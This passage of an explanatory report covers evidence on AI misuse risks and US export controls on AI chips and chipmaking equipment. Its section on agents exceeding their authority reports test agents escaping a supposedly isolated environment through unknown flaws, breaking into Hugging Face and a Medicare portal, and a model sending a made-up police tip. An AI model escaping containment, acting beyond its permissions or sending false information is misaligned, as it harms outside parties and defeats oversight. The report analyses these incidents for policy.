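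The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not give novices the skills of virologists in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about December 2026, because the models have improved greatly and people have had more practice using them. It also did not test trained scientists, who would make fewer basic mistakes and could ask better questions. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

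In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements are compatible with the trial, because a model can help a team with money, equipment and expertise and still leave a beginner unable to get past basic problems in the lab.

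There is even less public evidence on chemistry, which the trial did not cover. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in December 2026 that her agency was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The CBS News account of her speech gives no example. Intelligence agencies may know of cases that they can't discuss, but outsiders can't assess them. For now, the case for precautions in biology and chemistry depends more on how bad an attack could be than on proof that AI makes one likely.

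### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. OpenAI had not told them to. According to Booz Allen, the agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but they found previously unknown flaws, escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's working systems. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

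Another agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health payments. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* One of Anthropic's models also sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and no one noticed for 72 days.

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected someone outside the company. An executive at the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, thinks the true number is probably over 80. His firm sells protection against this kind of incident, but he is right that the companies decide what to disclose and that some took months to do it.

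These incidents show that an AI system can be dangerous without anyone intending harm. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have hostile aims of their own. Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to human error. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left the machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent that mistakes a real company for a fake one and attacks it is dangerous, but its developer can fix part of the problem by checking the network connection.

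Nobody has published how many tests the companies ran. Thirty incidents would be alarming if they came from a few thousand tests, but would suggest that the controls usually work if they came from a hundred million. The disclosed cases involved entering systems and sending false information, which is far less serious than shutting down a power grid.

This evidence supports Ball and Buchanan's proposal for audits more than their proposal for export controls. The agents belonged to American companies and ran with those companies' permission, so export controls would not have stopped them. An auditor could have asked whether a supposedly sealed test environment really was sealed.

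### How far the sceptics are right

Developers gain from alarming claims, because a model that can break into anything sounds worth paying for and a company that warns of danger looks responsible. This incentive is a good reason to discount Anthropic's unverified estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws. It doesn't explain the Zero Energy results well, because AISI built the range and ran the tests itself. It also doesn't fit the agent incidents well. OpenAI had little to gain from telling a foreign government that its software had got into a health payments portal, and the long delay suggests that companies may also understate dangers when the facts embarrass them.

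Sceptics also point out that defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and first gave access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic (2026) has since expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, to let other security teams apply. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end. They cite the example of fuzzers, which feed software random input until it crashes. These programs once worried security experts but are now a standard way to make software safer. Carlini and colleagues accept, however, that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

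Even after someone finds a flaw, someone has to write the repair, and every hospital and water company that uses the software has to install it. Some old equipment can't take updates at all. Attackers need only one unrepaired machine, and Google's exploit_agent case shows how they can use the repair itself as a guide to the flaw. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. It also expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security, and after that a developer's restrictions on access to its own model will matter much less.

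The sceptics' strongest argument is that real-world harm is still limited. Most known attacks use AI as an assistant, and most big breaches still start with a stolen password or an unpatched system. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while its successor succeeded in every completed run, so the limited harm from last year's models offers limited reassurance about newer ones.

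## How do export controls on AI chips work, and how have they changed since 2025?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the performance limits above which an AI chip needs a licence for China. Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened the rules in response. Since 2025 the bigger changes have been in which chips the government will license. The Trump administration banned one Nvidia chip in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December agreed to license a much faster one, the H200. A year later H200 sales to China had stopped, apparently because of Beijing, and Congress was close to passing stricter rules.

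### How a rule picks out a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a simple count would depend on which number format the maker chose to advertise. Multiplying by the length largely corrects for this.

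Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The rule excludes sparsity, so the relevant figure is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip does half as many operations of twice the length. The older H100 also has the same TPP, because the H200 differs from it mainly in memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, equating 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 each.

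The makers' published figures give these results for five chips:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Since October 2023 the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses performance density, the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a company could sell small chips that each fell below the TPP limit, and a customer could connect several to do the work of a large one.

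The H20 shows how a designer can work around both measures. Below the main limit, BIS set a lower tier of control for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their performance density reached 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just over 1% below the first threshold. Its processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Khawam notes that Nvidia designed the chip to fall below the thresholds. This was legal, and because the limits are published, any chip designer can see how fast a product can be before it needs a licence.

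TPP is also a poor guide to inference. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word), and it often spends longer reading than calculating. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20, which can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 48 for an H100. The H20 is faster at this task despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP, although the H100 is faster when serving many users at once. Newer rules and bills therefore use memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, as a third measure.

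### From the first limits to the H20 ban

BIS imposed the first limits in October 2022, citing China's use of civilian technology to modernise its armed forces (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on performance density, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits.

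In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and controlled the weights of some AI models as well as chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May but did not formally repeal it for another 18 months. Meanwhile, exporters were unsure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

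In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of connection to other chips, so reducing the processing speed a little further would not have avoided it.

In July the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks they more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for a better chip. If so, the tactic succeeded in December, when Trump said, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

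### The terms for selling the H200

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would have more influence if Chinese AI ran on American chips. On this view, refusing to sell sends customers to Huawei and takes revenue from Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

BIS set those conditions in January 2026, when it began to review H200 applications case by case. A chip qualified only if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,920, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit the H200 and MI325X, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits.

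The new policy covered only exports from the United States. An application to send the same chips to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. An independent laboratory tested the chips in the United States, and the US government collected a 25% tariff on them.

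Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers and that each Chinese buyer screened its own customers. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Some of these terms are much easier to enforce than others. An American laboratory can measure a chip's speed and an accountant can count shipments, but neither can find out who is using the chip in Shanghai a year later. Khawam quotes Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no permissive policy could protect national security, and that the United States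 should sell China no AI chips.

### How many chips China received

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing figures that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

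From December 2025 through May 2026, Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Buyer screening did not exclude these companies, even though all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have links to the Chinese military.

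Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's decision, rather than American rules, kept these chips off the mainland.

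On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the three months to 25 October, though Financial Express notes that this total covers a whole family of products. At the H100's 2022 price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Either the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is too high, or those chips built up over several quarters or include some that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

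American licence terms were thus not the main limit on the H200 in China by late 2026. This offers little reassurance to people who want strict controls, because the chips in Hong Kong could quickly reach nearby Shenzhen if Beijing changes its mind.

### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether that covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them to a Chinese customer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's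 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, though companies had less need for smuggled chips when they could rent openly.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, led the bipartisan group of House members who introduced it, and the House has passed it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled chips if that use might seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

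Cremean objected to an early version of the bill because universities might have needed licences before foreign students could use AI chips over a network. The requirement of a serious risk resolves much of this objection if officials apply it narrowly.

BIS acted before the Senate did. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. By the calculation above, a data centre could give such companies access to up to 757 H200s without its supplier needing a licence.

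The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Johor that has served only Malaysian companies would need a licence before letting a Chinese company use more than the limit. Operators that were already letting Chinese companies exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. Three unconnected sites with 700 H200s each would appear to stay below it. Together they would be of little use for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work much better for inference, since each site can answer its own users. The rule therefore seems likely to hamper Chinese training abroad more than Chinese AI services.

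The same rule finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide system of chip controls. It also restored part of that system by adding licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration thought diversion was likely. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, or with its lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act, which it would hardly have needed if it already had this power. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual credit that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A law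 would settle whether BIS has the authority, and would be harder for a later administration to repeal than a regulation.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act addressed a different problem, that chipmakers might sell China chips that American companies wanted. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it in 2025 with support from Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would have given American customers a right of first refusal, so a company such as Nvidia could not have exported advanced chips to China or another country under an arms embargo until it had filled American orders for them.

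Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the proposal "detrimental" to the United States. The Senate passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

Banks confronted Huang a year later at a Senate hearing. Huang had just said that the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Huang said he did not recall his earlier remark and did not know the bill's details.

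Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 licence terms, which protect American supply and limit China's share. But the bill had an obvious weakness as a security measure, because it would not have stopped the remaining chips from going to China once American companies had enough.

### A say for Congress

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House in December 2025, with 15 other Republicans as co-sponsors. House Democrats also supported it in the January 2026 committee vote, which was 42 to 2. Banks and Warren sponsor it in the Senate.

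The committee's version had two tiers. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale to China, Russia or another adversary. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

This procedure comes from the law on arms sales, where Khawam counts about 300 attempts that used it to block a sale, none successful. He argues that the informal talks before the deadline matter more, because officials can quietly withdraw a sale that would cause trouble. But those talks depend on goodwill, and an administration that opposes the bill may not offer much. Publicity may be the more reliable benefit. Mast released the H200 figures months after the approvals, whereas under his bill Congress would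 have learned of the sales while it could still object.

Under the much stricter second tier, Commerce would have to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, with no exception for emergencies. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower tier's processing limits. Nvidia could still export the H200 if Congress did not object, but not a new chip designed to replace it. Khawam thinks the H20 probably falls below the bill's processing limits but might still exceed its limits on memory bandwidth.

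Sacks opposed the bill because it would limit the president's freedom to decide. ArcaMax reported that he shared a post calling it a handicap on Trump's ability to position the country against China, and added "Correct". Mast replied that Nvidia was "fighting to sell millions of advanced AI chips to Chinese military companies". At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, he argued that computing power sold for civilian use in China is also available to its military, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026).

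Sacks is right that the bill would constrain the president, but Congress appears to have the authority to do that. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports largely through powers that Congress has delegated to them. Khawam cites as precedent a 1998 law in which Congress tightened the rules on exporting commercial satellites.

A former congressman who voted for that law now regards it as a warning. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he writes that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact, and he fears that chip customers will do the same. Satellite buyers could find good enough suppliers elsewhere, however, while China's chipmakers still can't meet demand at home. The comparison will fit better as Huawei improves.

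### Checking where a chip is

Every rule so far depends on knowing where chips go after the sale. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal whether they have ended up in a forbidden country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the bill in the House, and Mast's committee approved it in March 2026.

The committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that Commerce could choose among several methods, including software, special hardware and data centre inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, since an operator who knows the date can temporarily borrow the missing chips. Surprise inspections would make this deception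 much harder.

Another method is to time a signal. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A trusted server there sends one of them a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the key shows that the right chip replied.

Say the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so each leg took 2 milliseconds on average. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away:

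maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal would take more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light, and about 26 through optical fibre, which carries signals at roughly two-thirds of that speed. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away.

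A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less than a fast one. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres of the server, including in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a bad connection. The server's position also matters, because a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from part of southern China. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, a different machine could reply in its place while the chip was already in China.

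The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the bill's security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking was feasible.

Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's objection. On 30 November 2026 it announced that many foreign companies renting out its chips would have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show where the chips are when the US government carries out an audit. The announcement makes it hard to maintain that location tracking is impossible, but it does not prove that every method in the bill would work, because software that a customer runs is easier to tamper with than a key built into the chip.

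Even perfect location tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A company in Beijing can remotely use a chip that is in a data centre in Johor, where its owner says it is.

### The defence bill

By December 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, were close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version had included all three, while the version the House passed had no comparable provisions. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to all three on 3 December and was the last leader whose consent the negotiators needed.

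The OVERWATCH Act had changed by then and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported its measures against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The White House had added provisions on the same subject but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

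Politics had moved in the sponsors' favour. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become Speaker of the House in January, promised to work to keep the chip measures in the defence bill. A scandal at Nvidia also helped the bills by weakening the company's support in Washington. Huang stepped down for 11 days in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China, a claim that Beijing calls unfounded.

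Both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three measures, so unless the Senate passes it separately before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

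## Why control chipmaking equipment as well?

Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China does not stop Chinese companies from making their own. Supporters of strict controls therefore want to restrict chipmaking equipment too, above all lithography machines. Much of this equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, so to block China's access, the United States has to persuade its allies or override them.

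### How lithography limits a chip

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and chemicals then wash away part of the coating. Other machines etch the uncovered material or add new material, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns let a designer fit more transistors into the same area, and smaller transistors generally use less power.

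The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In a single exposure, the closest that parallel lines can be, measured from the centre of one to the centre of the next, is:

smallest spacing = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nanometres. The standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine has an aperture of 0.33, but its shorter wavelength of 13.5 nanometres lowers the limit to about 20 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses because air and glass absorb the light.

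The chip industry labels its manufacturing generations in nanometres, but the labels no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip. On a typical "7-nanometre" chip, the tightest wires are about 40 nanometres apart, too close for a single immersion exposure. A factory can instead print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and then print the lines in between. This is called multiple patterning, and some layers need more than two passes. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, without EUV.

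Each extra pass takes machine time, has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and can ruin the chip. Suppose each pass spoils 1% of chips and ten layers need fine patterns. About 90% of the chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 67% survive with four. Real factories have different losses, but the older machine's disadvantage grows with each generation of chips, as more layers need more passes. China can therefore make near-leading chips without EUV, but it gets fewer working chips from each wafer and pays more for each one.

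### Ball's testimony

In July 2019 President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China. Ball praised that decision in testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 20 November 2025, but argued that China had advanced anyway because it could still buy much of the other equipment it needed.

Ball's main example was the immersion DUV machine. A factory can use the same machine to make 28-nanometre chips, which China may produce freely, and 7-nanometre chips, which American controls are meant to prevent. The Dutch government restricts many immersion machines but lets certain Chinese firms buy some, such as ASML's NXT:1980i, to make older chips. Ball said the buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines, but he gave no figures for how common either practice is. Still, a licence based on the buyer's stated purpose is weak protection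 when the machine can make the prohibited chips equally well.

According to Ball, China uses ASML's immersion machines to make all its advanced AI processors and all its high-bandwidth memory. Restricting one company's product could therefore limit China's supply of both parts of an AI chip. Ball also questioned whether the allies should help China make older chips at all. Cars and household appliances need these chips, and China had recently used its control of rare earth magnets to pressure other countries. He left that question to the subcommittee.

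American toolmakers had a separate complaint, that they were losing business while Chinese factories still got the equipment. The rules largely bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling Chinese firms their advanced tools for etching, depositing and measuring materials. Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell tools that do the same jobs, and Ball said that foreign competitors' sales to China had jumped.

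Ball also wanted controls on subcomponents, the specialised parts inside the machines. American and allied firms could still sell China some of these parts, even those for EUV machines, although no one may sell it a complete EUV machine. A Chinese toolmaker could use the parts in its own machines or study them to learn how to copy them.

He recommended diplomacy first. If it did not work soon, he wanted the United States to apply the foreign direct product rule to the allies' equipment. He acknowledged that controls on equipment could harm American firms if their foreign competitors did not face the same limits.

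### What the MATCH Act would do

Five months later Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a House bill that follows much of this plan. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 36 to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50.

By then Baumgartner had softened the bill. The table compares the original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the replacement he offered in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

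| | Original bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Policy on sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Denial | Licence required |
| Immersion lithography | Restricted by name | Restricted by control-list number |
| Cryogenic etching | Restricted by name | Not named |
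| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

Both versions have two kinds of restriction. One applies to every buyer in China and covers immersion lithography machines and any other tool that China can't make in large numbers and to the standard of the market leader. The original version also named cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes into very cold wafers and are useful for making memory chips. The revised version doesn't name them, so a countrywide ban would no longer be automatic, but officials could still restrict them if they decided that China had no comparable product.

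The other restriction applies to particular factories and covers almost anything made with American technology, including spare parts. It applies to both the older and the advanced plants of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and of the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that this is meant to stop the companies from buying tools for an older plant and later moving them to an advanced one. Any other Chinese factory that makes advanced chips would also face the restriction, so an advanced Huawei plant would be covered even if the bill did not name Huawei. Hua Hong's older plants would probably not be covered. The bill also covers Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, but exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

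Under the substitute, American diplomats would start asking allied governments for matching controls as soon as the bill became law. After 240 days, officials would have to certify that the allies had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to companies in the countries on that list. It could claim authority over a Dutch machine because it contained a single American part, or restrict the supply of American components to the machine's maker. BIS would then send is-informed letters to the chief executives of the affected companies. An ally that adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted.

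The substitute also states that it does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. The sponsors may have included this provision to keep American firms from facing stricter rules than their rivals. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could try to use it as an excuse not to act.

### Repairs as well as sales

A lithography machine needs constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. Some of these factories are known to make advanced chips. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work. A ban on new sales leaves China with the machines it has already bought, but a ban on servicing could gradually put some of them out of use. The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly, to include remote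 software updates, staff training and advice on maintenance.

Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without support from their manufacturers. ChinaTalk is doubtful, because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of other parts. It is hard to predict how many machines would fail, but running them would almost certainly become slower and more expensive.

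The servicing rule was equipment makers' main gain in the negotiations over the defence bill. Eastland reported that by early December the bill would require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools, but would not ban the work outright. The concession may be small, because the committee's substitute already required a licence rather than imposing a ban. The substitute also had officials certify that they judged servicing applications by the same standard as sales, which was a presumption of denial. If the final law does the same, ASML may rarely get permission.

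In early December 2026, the defence bill that was to carry the MATCH Act had not yet become law. ChinaTalk describes the Act as close to permanent, but both House texts would expire after five years.

### What ASML could lose

ASML expects revenue of €44 to €45 billion in 2026, with about 20%, or €9 billion, from China, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie*. The MATCH Act would put most of the revenue from China at risk, but not all, since some comes from other products and from foreign-owned factories.

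According to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, David Dai of Bernstein Research estimates that a complete ban on immersion lithography sales to China would threaten 16% of ASML's current revenue, or about €7 billion. In JPMorgan's worst case, a law takes effect in 2028 and leaves revenue about 10% and earnings per share about 12% below the bank's forecasts, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Holding Aktie als Euro Stoxx 50 Verlierer am Mittag*. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Dai was estimating how much current business is exposed and stressed that he was not forecasting an immediate fall in revenue.

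ASML could also recover some of the loss by selling to other customers. Its managers expect demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what the company can build. Much of that demand is for EUV, and ASML can't simply turn an immersion machine into an EUV one. But factories that use EUV also need immersion machines for their less demanding layers, so ASML could probably sell them some of the machines meant for China. Lost servicing income would be harder to replace, because the machines ASML services there can't be sold to someone else.

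This weakens the financial objection. The objection would be stronger if the boom in AI spending ended, because ASML would then lose its sales to China just as its other customers cut their orders.

### The allies' objection

The Dutch government objects partly to the US deciding what ASML can export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) gives sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML as the government's reasons. The Netherlands already restricts many of the same machines, and it can reasonably want to make that decision itself.

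Other European governments have taken its side. After meeting the US trade representative, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed, according to *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt. France's trade minister said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to ask Washington not to enforce the law if Congress passed it, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

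Supporters reply that the United States has already tried persuasion. It tightened its own rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but years later important gaps remained. A deadline gives American diplomats more leverage, but it also gives Chinese factories up to 300 days to buy whatever they can before the controls take effect, a danger noted in the bill.

The threat depends on ASML's need for American technology, and repeated threats would give the company a reason to use less of it. That would be difficult because Cymer, which makes many of ASML's light sources, is based in San Diego. ASML could more easily replace simpler American parts that a European or Japanese supplier could learn to make.

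China has objected too. After the House committee's vote, its commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Malay Mail's *China denounces US House panel move to tighten chip tool export controls* (2026). In July its Washington embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China could use its control of rare earth magnets to retaliate, which could hurt the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States.

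### Would China build its own machines sooner?

The most serious objection is that the controls could speed up China's efforts to replace foreign equipment. A Chinese factory has little reason to risk an unproven local machine while it can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron. Losing that access forces it to use the local machine, and its orders and complaints then help the local toolmaker improve.

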